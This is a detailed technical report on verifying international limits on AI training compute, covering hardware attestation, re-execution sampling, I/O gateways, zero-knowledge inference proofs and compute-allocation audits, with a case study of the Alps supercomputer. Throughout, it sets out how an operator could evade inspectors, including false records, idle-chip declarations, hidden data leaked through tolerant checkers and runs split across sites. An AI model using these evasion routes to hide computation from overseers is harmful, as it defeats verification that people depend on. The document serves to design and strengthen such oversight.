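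The argument is also unreliable as a rule about power levels. Rahman and Tajdari cite Microsoft data in which inference drew less power than training. This may be the usual pattern, but reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and then learns from their scores, can reverse it. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that when developers trained the Olmo 3 models this way, the chips writing answers drew about 600 watts each. The chips updating the weights drew only 130–220 watts and spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. An inspector looking for the chips that drew the most power would have picked the ones doing inference.

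Energy becomes a much better test when inspectors know how the declared inference ran. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that predicts the energy of token generation from the number of requests sharing each step, the length of the text and the time taken. After calibration for each model and type of chip, its predictions for new workloads were within 3.73% of the measured averages. Inspectors could use the formula, much as they would use re-execution, to estimate how much energy the declared work should have used, and treat any large excess as unexplained. But they would need trustworthy records of all three quantities, and an operator hiding a training run would have good reason to falsify them.

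## How can inspectors check that a declared job really ran?

Inspectors can check a declared job by rerunning a small part of it, or by obtaining a signed or mathematical proof that it ran. But these checks don't prove that nothing else ran. A data centre could answer users' questions as declared while training a forbidden model on its spare chips. To rule that out, inspectors have to account for all of the site's capacity, including the time when its chips were supposedly idle.

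Inspectors can account for much of the chip time by checking declared jobs, because hidden training can't have used the time that genuine declared work took up. The methods differ mainly in what inspectors have to trust, which ranges from a chip's manufacturer to a mathematical proof.

### Attestation

Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about what software a machine is running. Some commercial processors and AI accelerators, including the H100, already offer a form of it. It has four steps:

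1. Secure boot: when the machine starts, code built permanently into the chip checks the digital signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software checks the piece after it, and so on.
2. Measurement: the chip calculates a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
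3. Signed statement: the inspector sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns that number with its list of hashes, signed with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The inspector's check: a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the statement isn't an old one. The inspector then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

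A valid statement identifies the program that the chip loaded, but not necessarily what the program did. PyTorch, for example, can both train a model and serve one. Inspectors would therefore have to approve a particular serving program and confirm that it can't change the weights or load other code. The statement also covers only the chip that signed it, so an operator could provide statements for half of a cluster and train on the other half.

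Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken commercial versions of this technology. Unlike cloud customers, operators have that access.

Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector checking an American data centre, for instance, would be relying on Nvidia's keys. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that rival states are unlikely to trust a manufacturer in this way, because it might be unable to protect its products from foreign governments or from its own.

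Cankaya also doesn't expect the two sides to solve this by designing a chip together. Researchers have shown that a factory could add a hidden weakness to a chip without adding any circuits, which makes the change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

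### Chips built for inspection

O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, describe future accelerators that would help inspectors by reporting how much computing a training run used, or which techniques it used, without revealing the model. Such a chip might contain a secure meter and a counter that can only go up. Unlike ordinary attestation, a counter that covered every operation would record hidden work as well as declared work.

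They also suggest encrypting the links between accelerators. This could show inspectors which chips are working together and limit how many chips anyone can connect. Such a limit would make a large training run much harder without requiring inspectors to identify the work on each chip.

James Petrie and colleagues have developed a more general design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It places the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which monitors the accelerator and can block work that breaks the rules. The parties to an agreement could update those rules without replacing the chips.

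None of this is ready for use between rival states. Besides tampering, O'Gara and colleagues list privacy, cost, the time needed to deploy the hardware, and the variety of chip and network designs as open challenges. Cankaya points out that new AI hardware takes years to produce. An agreement that began soon would therefore have to cover a very large number of accelerators without these features, so much of the recent work tries to add checks to existing data centres.

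### Training transcripts

Some declared jobs will be training runs, since the draft treaty allows smaller runs with approval. The main proposal for checking them, from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is for developers to keep a training transcript containing the training data, the code, the settings and a series of snapshots of the weights. Jia and colleagues suggested a similar record in 2021 as a way to prove who had trained a model.

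In Shavit's scheme, each accelerator occasionally stores a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors later collect these hashes from a random sample of chips, and the operator has to explain each one with a transcript of the training run. To test the transcript, inspectors load one weight snapshot from it, repeat the recorded training steps, and check whether they reach the next snapshot.

Repeating the steps between two consecutive snapshots takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. If a permitted run of 10^23 FLOP has 1,000 evenly spaced snapshots, repeating one such segment takes 10^20 FLOP, or about three days on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier.

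A stored hash that matches no transcript is also evidence of an undeclared run. But like telemetry, the hashes are useful only if the operator can't forge or suppress them.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud showed in 2023 that a model usually fits data it has just seen a little better than data it hasn't reached yet. Inspectors can use that difference to check whether a snapshot in a training transcript really came just after the declared batch of data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that cryptographic proofs could eventually cover training too. For now, they write, rules based on training compute depend on developers' own reports because no technical method for verifying training exists.

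Methods for checking inference are more developed than methods for checking training, likely in part because inspectors can check each answer on its own, whereas a training step depends on all the steps before it.

### Running a random sample again

Inspectors can check inference by re-execution, which means running a sample of the declared work again on machines they trust and comparing the results. The operator records each request, its answer, the model and the settings. It then gives the inspectors a hash of every record, which commits the operator to the contents without revealing them. The inspectors choose which records to test only after they have the hashes, so the operator can't correct false records once it learns which ones will be tested.

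If a share p of the records is false and inspectors test k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors test 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. These odds are almost the same whether the site has a hundred thousand records or a billion.

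Inspectors need to test more records at a larger site, because a given training run takes up a smaller share of the site's work. The table shows how many records they would need to test for a 95% chance of catching a run of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days of records, assuming that every record represents the same amount of computing and that the operator used false records to cover the whole run.

| Accelerators at the site | Share of 30 days' computing | Records to test |
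|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | about 30 |
| 100,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

If some records represented far more computing than others, an operator could use a few large ones to hide a run. Inspectors could prevent this by making the chance of checking a record proportional to the computing it represents, or by limiting the size of each record. A size limit suits inference well, because anyone with the fixed model can reproduce an answer from the request and a few settings. Reproducing one step of a large training run also requires the weights left by the previous steps.

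The more important assumption is that the operator needs false records to hide training. It could instead declare the chips idle and leave the training out of the records. Every record inspectors tested would then pass, however many they chose.

Cankaya argues that sampling works especially well against a state that wants to cheat in secret, because inspectors need to catch it only once. This is true if a failed test is clear evidence of cheating. But if 0.1% of honest records failed because of hardware faults or software errors, 300 tests would produce at least one failure 26% of the time. Cankaya says the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating failures, but doesn't specify one.

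### Why an honest rerun may not match

Two honest runs of the same model on the same request can give slightly different results, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations can therefore change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

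An accelerator splits large sums among thousands of arithmetic units, and the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together. A different order can slightly change the result. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

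One solution is to compare the calculations instead of the finished text. *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, stores compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate results. The fingerprints are designed to tolerate differences in chips and in the order of arithmetic. In its tests, they revealed every change to the model, the prompt or the number format, with no false alarms. Checking is also much faster than the original computation, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all the words together instead of generating them one at a time.

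Another solution is to reproduce the original rounding exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows this is possible on Nvidia hardware without slowing the original job, provided the software avoids one class of operation whose order can vary. The operator has to record the chip model, the exact weights and details such as how many requests the chip handled together. Inspectors can then rerun the job on identical chips, or with software that imitates the chips' rounding.

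Inspectors who try to reproduce a job's results exactly can use rounding differences as evidence. If the operator lied about the software or about which requests the chip processed together, the last digits may not match. Some developers use software that gives the same result no matter how many requests share the chip. This makes checking simpler but removes a clue about how efficiently the operator was using its hardware.

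### Recording everything that enters and leaves

An operator that writes its own records could simply leave some answers out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording all the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors have something to compare the records with. All of it would pass through a gateway:

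1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's label where the operator could hide information, and sends messages out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a code.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and gives only these hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes. The operator has to produce the matching data and show which declared jobs account for it.

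Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Each supplies some of the devices, and passive splitters copy the light signals so that each side can watch what the other's devices send. A splitter is essentially a piece of fused glass fibre with no software or circuits, so it is far easier to inspect than a chip. The operator can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nothing else is reaching the inspectors. Both sides also contribute to the random numbers that the gateway uses, so neither can choose them.

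The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden training out of the cluster, whether as a finished model or as answers from that model. It doesn't stop the training itself. An operator that trained a forbidden model inside the cluster would have to send the model's answers through the gateway to sell them, and there they would fail re-execution with the declared model.

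How well this works depends on how exactly inspectors can reproduce the answers. If a checker tolerates small differences, the operator can use them to carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one existing checking method leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. That is tiny for a single answer, but 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

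At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leave the site in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the whole site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. It is still a strong reason to prefer exact reproduction, which could prevent most of this leakage.

Even a nearly perfect gateway would let through a few bits, and a short message could be valuable if it summarised the result of a large hidden computation. The operator might also send data by radio or along a power line, or have someone carry a storage drive out. The scheme therefore needs guards and sensors around the cluster.

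Nobody has built the complete gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They argue that commercial network equipment already does the gateway's separate tasks at the higher speed.

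### Where to open the records

The sampled records may contain users' private messages, and rerunning them requires the model's weights. A company won't want to give either to a foreign inspector, but inspectors can't rely on a result from the operator's own computer.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), a University of Oxford report, treats this as a problem of verifiable confidential computing, which means proving facts about a computation without revealing its contents. One option is a jointly verified data centre, where both states check the building and equipment so that both can accept the results. Inspectors need to rerun only a small sample of the declared work there, so the centre could be far smaller than the sites they check.

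Cankaya would instead put an isolated room inside the operator's own site. Each side installs its own computer there, and both receive the same records. Each computer confirms that the records match the hashes, reruns the job and checks whether it complies with the agreement. A verdict leaves the room only if both computers produce the same one, and the operator can see everything that leaves.

A missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failure by the operator. If a rerun gives a different answer or the computers disagree, an investigation is needed, since a technical fault could cause either. Cankaya thinks the whole system would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to win political and commercial support.

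Both arrangements depend on the operator letting the inspectors' computer handle its code, even if no person reads it. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but much less so for a nuclear weapons simulation.

### Cryptographic proof of inference

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a shared room. The operator would prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the inspectors could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the model. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing work from 2024, describes them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

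In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that reveals nothing about the secret data used to produce it. Broadly, such systems turn a computation into a large set of equations and encode them so that one wrong step causes errors in many places. The checker can then examine a few random places instead of repeating the whole computation.

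Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the cost of each stage for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | about 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing a proof | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
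| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Proving still took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference across Anthropic's tests, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A company serving users with 10,000 accelerators would need at least another 720,000 to prove every answer.

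However, inspectors could ask for FlashProve proofs of only a random sample of 300 requests. If each request were 1,024 tokens long, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 47 minutes, and an ordinary processor could check them in an hour and a half. As with re-execution, the operator would have to commit to its answers before the inspectors chose which ones to test.

In a related approach, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the computation behind an answer into chunks and proves only some of them, which makes the method usable on models with up to 70 billion weights. The paper also notes that a proof isn't evidence that the original job ran at the time or on the machine the operator declared, because it covers a mathematically exact version of the computation, which the operator may run later to produce the proof.

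A FlashProve proof can show that an approved model produced a given answer, but not which chip did the work or what the other chips were doing. This limits the use Constantin reports for FlashProve, in which regulators could check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) makes the more modest claim that such proofs could contribute to a set of tools for verifying rules on the pace of AI development.

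The software also needs further checking. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the fast program match. A slower checker written in Lean gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof.

Commercial demand may help this technology develop faster than tools that only a treaty would need. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, says that current methods could prove which version of a model is running, and that this would help companies detect tampering by insiders. In August 2026, a company called Attestable reported a speed of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that outsiders could not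 repeat the test at the time.

### Accounting for the remaining capacity

A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 1% of a month's capacity at a site with 100,000 H100s. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of that capacity, even if every declared job is genuine. At a site with 1,000 chips, a much rougher account would be enough.

The declared jobs won't fill the whole month, because demand for a chatbot falls at night, machines break down, and operators keep some in reserve. The operator can also exaggerate how much chip time a job needed. For example, it could process 32 requests at a time, claim it processed only 8, and use the time saved for training. By re-running the job on identical chips, inspectors could measure how long it should have taken with the declared settings, and they might be able to tell from the exact rounding whether the operator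 really used those settings.

The simplest way to deal with long idle periods would be to switch off unneeded machines under supervision. For shorter ones, an operator could run puzzles or memory tests like those of Monfared and colleagues to prove that its chips were occupied. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers requiring such proofs for more than 95% of a developer's computing, so that less than 5% is left for secretly generating the model answers used in reinforcement learning.

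Accounting for 95% of a very large site's computing would not be enough to enforce the draft treaty's ban, and neither would a power bound of similar size. The remaining 5% of a 100,000-chip site could complete about five training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

Inspectors could also make the spare capacity less useful for training by regularly erasing the machines' memory and reloading only approved models. A training run has to keep its latest weights from one step to the next, so it would lose its progress unless the operator could save the weights elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests doing this every few minutes, but a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe one rack.

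Recording traffic on the links between accelerators would provide more direct evidence, because a large training run normally has to exchange gradients over them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding recorders there as an extra safeguard. But these links carry far more data than the site's outside connections, and even short delays on them slow the work, so monitoring them would be harder and more expensive.

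## What if training is mixed with inference or spread over many sites?

A data centre that runs only inference can still supply most of the work for a forbidden training run. So correctly classifying its work as inference doesn't always settle whether the operator is keeping to an agreement. Splitting a run among several sites causes a related problem, because each site may do only a small part of the work.

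### Inference as part of training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to problems such as programming tasks, and the developer then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answer-writing stage, called generation, is ordinary inference because the weights stay fixed while the model writes.

Generating answers takes less arithmetic than updating the weights, but more time. Generation uses two FLOP per weight for each token and the update uses six, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the total if the developer uses each answer once. But memory speed limits generation, which is why the chips updating Olmo 3's weights spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. With equal numbers of chips on each stage, generation would take up about 80% of the time chips spend working, and its share would be higher with more chips generating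 answers.

The two stages exchange only text and weights, so a developer can run them in different places. Suppose that in each round, a model with 100 billion weights generates 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. Site A generates the answers on 4,000 chips, and site B updates the weights on 1,000. If each chip at B does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second and each chip at A does a twelfth of that because of the memory limit, each stage takes 25 minutes. A can generate the next answers while B trains on the previous ones.

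| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Work | Inference only | Training |
| Arithmetic per round | 2×10^20 FLOP | 6×10^20 FLOP |
| Power pattern | Bulk inference | Training rhythm, unless the operator smooths it |
| Data sent to the other site per round | About 4 gigabytes of text | About 200 gigabytes of new weights |

Site A would hold four-fifths of the project's chips, but an inspector there would find no training. The site's answers would even pass re-execution if the operator supplied the weights for each round. The best clue would be the 200 gigabytes of new weights arriving every 25 minutes, because a company serving a finished model has no reason to replace it that often. A developer that trained only a small add-on to the model would send much less data.

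Site B's arithmetic alone would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. If site A's arithmetic counted too, it would take 22 days. The parties to an agreement therefore have to decide whether generation counts towards the size of a run.

Developers also use one finished model to write training examples for another. This is harder to detect because the first model never changes. No new weights arrive at the site where it runs, and every answer passes re-execution. This work differs from ordinary service only in how the text is later used, which no instrument at that site can measure.

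### One run at several sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because its chips exchange gradients at every step, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) that need far less traffic between sites:

1. Each site starts with a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
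2. It trains that copy for a number of steps in the usual way, with its own chips exchanging gradients at each step.
3. It calculates how far its weights have moved, compresses the result and sends it to the other sites.
4. The sites average these changes, apply them to the model and start again from the same weights.

For a model with 160 billion weights, an uncompressed update at two bytes per weight would be 320 gigabytes. Rahman assumes, based on a published run called Covenant-72B, that developers can compress updates 150-fold. The compressed update would be about 2 gigabytes and take around three minutes to send at 100 megabits per second, a speed available to many homes. In newer versions of the method, the chips keep training while they exchange updates.

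This saving in traffic makes training less efficient. Rahman estimates the loss from infrequent exchanges as:

efficiency = 1 − α × log₁₀(H)

Here H is the number of steps between exchanges, and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights. Exchanging every 50 steps therefore wastes about 9% of the computing. Averaging many copies that have learned from different data usually wastes more. Rahman compares training to walking downhill towards lower error. If two copies descend parallel valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them. In the runs Rahman modelled, averaging alone left between 15% and 90% of the computing useful.

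Rahman looked for the cheapest way to train secretly for up to two years at sites with no more computing power than 16 H100s, the draft treaty's registration threshold. The table's last column combines Rahman's estimates of all these losses.

| Size of run, after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Computing used, relative to an efficient run at one site that produces an equally good model |
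|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 times |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 4.3 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 12 times |

Much of the penalty in the larger runs arises because such small sites don't have enough memory for a model of the best size, so the developer has to train a smaller one on too much data. Declared data centres with thousands of chips don't have this problem. Parshall, using a modified version of Rahman's simulator, found that extra sites hardly change the total computing unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. An operator could therefore probably divide a run among a few large declared sites with little loss of efficiency.

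The evidence for very large distributed runs is still limited. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the draft treaty's limit. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, with models of up to 16 billion weights, and extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. A run at ten large sites would need only ten copies, so its efficiency is less uncertain than that of a run at thousands of tiny sites.

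### Which signs survive the split

When training is spread over many sites, the traffic between them is a weak sign of it. Rahman finds that a small site could take part in a run above 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic, which is below the average upload speed of an American home. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, and the operator can vary its timing without slowing the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The operator could also delay an exchange by several training steps to break up a regular pattern.

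At a declared data centre, the traffic from compressed weight updates would be tiny compared with what users send and receive. A gateway that recorded all outgoing traffic would make these updates much harder to hide, since an inference service does not need to produce them.

The rhythm in each site's power draw remains, because the chips there still train in step between exchanges with other sites. Parshall, like Kimpson and colleagues, found that the timing of power draw can distinguish training from inference. But the sites' rhythms don't have to match, and each site runs only part of the job. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,000 chips for a month. Split evenly over ten sites with 10,000 chips each, it would use only 1% of the chips at each site, whereas the smallest main run in the site-meter simulations used 20% of the AI power.

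The limit on unexplained computing has to apply to all of an operator's sites together, because otherwise the operator could split a run so that each site stays under the limit. At one of these sites, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 10% of a month's capacity, so inspectors who could account for 95% of the computing would rule it out. If the operator spread the run over all ten sites, it would take only 1% of each site's capacity, which is within the 5% that inspectors leave unexplained.

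Spreading training over many sites has less effect on random checks of declared records. If 1% of the records at every site are false, 30 checks at one site have only a 26% chance of finding a false record. Doing 30 checks at each of the ten sites raises the combined chance to 95%, the same as 300 checks at a single site of 100,000 chips. These checks don't help if the operator declares the chips idle.

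A cloud customer could divide a training run among providers so that each sees only a small job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls this compute structuring and describes it as hard to detect unless providers share information. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that job classification becomes less accurate when training is spread over several providers.

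Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers track each customer's total chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. But if the threshold were 10^24 FLOP and a customer split a run of that size equally among ten providers, each would record a tenth of the threshold. To detect the full run, the providers would have to combine their totals and know who ultimately owned each account, because one developer could rent through several companies.

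Rahman thinks that limiting connection speeds and monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, and puts more weight on chip registries, whistleblowers and conventional intelligence work. A registry is mainly useful for finding secret sites, but inspectors could also use it to identify which declared sites belong to the same owner and should share one allowance.

### Allowing only approved models

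One response is to forbid training at most sites and let them run only models on an approved list. Inspectors would no longer have to judge whether a training run was small enough to be legal, because any training at those sites would be a violation. They would use re-execution or cryptographic proofs to check that each sampled answer came from an approved model, and they would account for the remaining chip time.

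In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, governments delay the development of superintelligence until 2040. Their verification plan would start with inference-only checks and add verified training later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would move their chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

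The main argument for this order is that the checks are easier and would let data centres keep working during a pause. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that the tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres, which could reopen once the tools were ready.

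An approved list would also disrupt reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, the model at site A changes every 25 minutes, so from the second round on, its answers would not match when re-executed with the approved weights. Cankaya's example rules for an agreement would require approval even for models a company uses only internally. Without that rule, an operator could describe generation as internal use and avoid the check.

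*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds two barriers. Regular memory erasure could destroy new weights before they had fully loaded, though erasure is still far too slow for this. Rerunning enough outputs could keep hidden data below 0.01% of what leaves the site, so site A could smuggle out only about 10 of its 100,000 answers per round. The article argues that either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that, without rapid AI-driven research, developers would need at least a year to find a way round them.

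Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on this approach. Lui doesn't consider it useless or propose moving straight to training verification. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits.

That trade-off matters for the draft treaty, which permits small training runs. If inspectors could verify only inference, they would have to ban those runs or move them to separate sites where they still couldn't check them reliably. The approved list also couldn't grow for long without some training to produce new models.

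An approved list also doesn't stop a permitted model from generating training data for a forbidden one. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. That leaves 15,000 untraced chips per million, which could do 10^24 FLOP in about two days if they matched H100s and worked together efficiently. At the ratio in the earlier example, they could also be used to train a model on all the text generated by 60,000 declared chips. Inspectors at the declared sites could confirm that every answer came from an approved model without knowing where the text went.

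### Auditing what the computing is for

The other response is to classify computing by whether the chips are training models or running inference. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing and let independent auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out how this could work. Lifland, Dean and Larsen all helped write *AI 2040*.

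Each company would log every job and the GPU-hours it used. For inference, the log would also include the user's account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. For research jobs, it would include the code and datasets. The company would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

The most important category is capabilities research and development, which includes training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms, and generating or filtering data. Inference inside the company, including generation for reinforcement learning, counts as capabilities or safety work depending on its purpose. Answers written for customers count towards capabilities if the company later trains on them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a copy of the proposal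 on the AI Futures Project's blog, illustrate the totals before and after a company moves computing away from capabilities work:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, with answers not used in training | 19% | 51% |
| Customer answers that feed into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
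| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These categories capture the uses of inference that a power meter or an approved list would miss. Splitting work among its own sites wouldn't help a company either, because the report combines them all. Auditing experiments as well as training runs could also help prevent a sudden burst of progress. Lifland argues that if an agreement delayed only the runs, better algorithms would accumulate unused and could cause such a burst once training resumed.

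The record of whether outputs feed into training is the weakest part of the log if auditors take it on trust, because a company can save an answer today and decide to train on it next year. Auditors could instead start from the datasets listed for each research job and require the company to show which earlier jobs produced them. Cankaya's example rules would support this, because developers would have to file hashes of their training data with an independent body and couldn't later change the data without detection. Neither the log nor the hashes would reveal training on the same text at an undeclared site or another company.

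Some customers also pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. For that traffic, the log would show the number of tokens but not the text, so auditors would have less evidence that the work was really for a customer.

### Could an audit be accurate to within 6%?

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. The 6% figure is a forecast about audits that companies have yet to adopt. They write that they published the proposal relatively quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

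Lifland divides the audit into two tasks, and the estimate depends on both. Auditors have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the reported uses, and that the company has no other computing. The second task needs chip inventories, power measurements or similar evidence from outside the log. Dean and Larsen are particularly concerned about computing that a company obtains from outside, for example by renting it. Lifland adds that a company could use another company's AI models for its own research, and would then appear in the other company's log as an ordinary customer.

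Classification is the other main concern. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, and that a company could misclassify it without explicit deception. They suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 other projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing each used. Suppose a company with the "after" totals in the table hid capabilities work equal to 1% of its computing among its other research, which takes up 11%. The sample would have about a 94% chance of including some of that work. But auditors would still have to use their judgement to recognise it from its description, and a larger sample wouldn't improve their judgement.

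Whether 6% is accurate enough depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's computing. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If the 6% is a share of total computing, a company that appears to be at the cap could really be using 21% for capabilities work. That is two-fifths over the cap, but less than a third of the 66% in their example without a cap. Even a somewhat inaccurate audit could therefore support a policy of slowing development.

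The same error would be far too large for the draft treaty, because 6% of 100,000 H100s could complete about six runs of 10^24 FLOP every month. Those 6,000 chips would need about 16 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

The estimate also applies only to companies. Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosures under laws that punish false reports. Such laws would give a chief executive and board a reason to investigate their own staff. A government hiding its own training run would have no such reason, and it could order the company to keep false records.

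## Can weather and climate computing hide a training run?

An operator could not easily hide a large training run behind a national weather forecast, because the forecast needs few chips and inspectors can closely predict how much computing it uses. Climate research would make hiding one much easier, since a climate model can use almost any amount of computing. Weather forecasts and climate models both now run on accelerators that can also train language models.

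Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), is a useful example because its operators publish a lot about it, and nothing suggests that they are hiding any training. Its main part has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 superchips. *Apertus* (2025) describes how Swiss researchers used Alps to train a family of openly released language models. The largest has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that is about 6×10^24 FLOP, or six times the draft treaty's limit. According to an abstract from the ISC supercomputing conference, the training used about 40% of the GH200s.

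### How Alps is divided

MeteoSwiss, Switzerland's national weather service, runs its forecasts on a separate cluster of 42 computers with 168 A100s, an older chip, according to Lapillonne, Hupp and colleagues (2026) in *Operational numerical weather prediction with ICON on GPUs (version 2024.10)*. A second cluster, in another city, is used for research and can take over if the first one fails.

CSCS uses software to divide the GH200s among several clusters. Its web pages list 4,800 superchips for machine learning (*Clariden*), 4,088 for general science (*Daint*) and 1,208 for weather and climate (*Santis*). The table shows how long each cluster would need for a training run if it did nothing else and its chips ran at about 40% of their peak speed.

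| Part of Alps | Accelerators | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| National forecasts | 168 A100s | 18 months | 150 years |
| Weather and climate research (Santis) | 1,208 GH200s | 24 days | 7 years |
| General science (Daint) | 4,088 GH200s | 7 days | 2 years |
| Machine learning (Clariden) | 4,800 GH200s | 6 days | 20 months |
| All the GH200s together | 10,752 GH200s | 3 days | 9 months |

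The boundaries between the GH200 clusters can move quickly. CSCS's *Gordon Bell runs 2026* announced that Clariden would grow to 2,300 computers, or 9,200 superchips, for six days in April 2026 so that teams competing for a supercomputing prize could run very large jobs. Santis would be unavailable for those six days, and CSCS allowed about five hours for the change. An inspector who had approved Santis as a climate cluster in March would have needed to check again in April, so it makes more sense to monitor all the GH200s as one site.

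### What used to separate the two kinds of work

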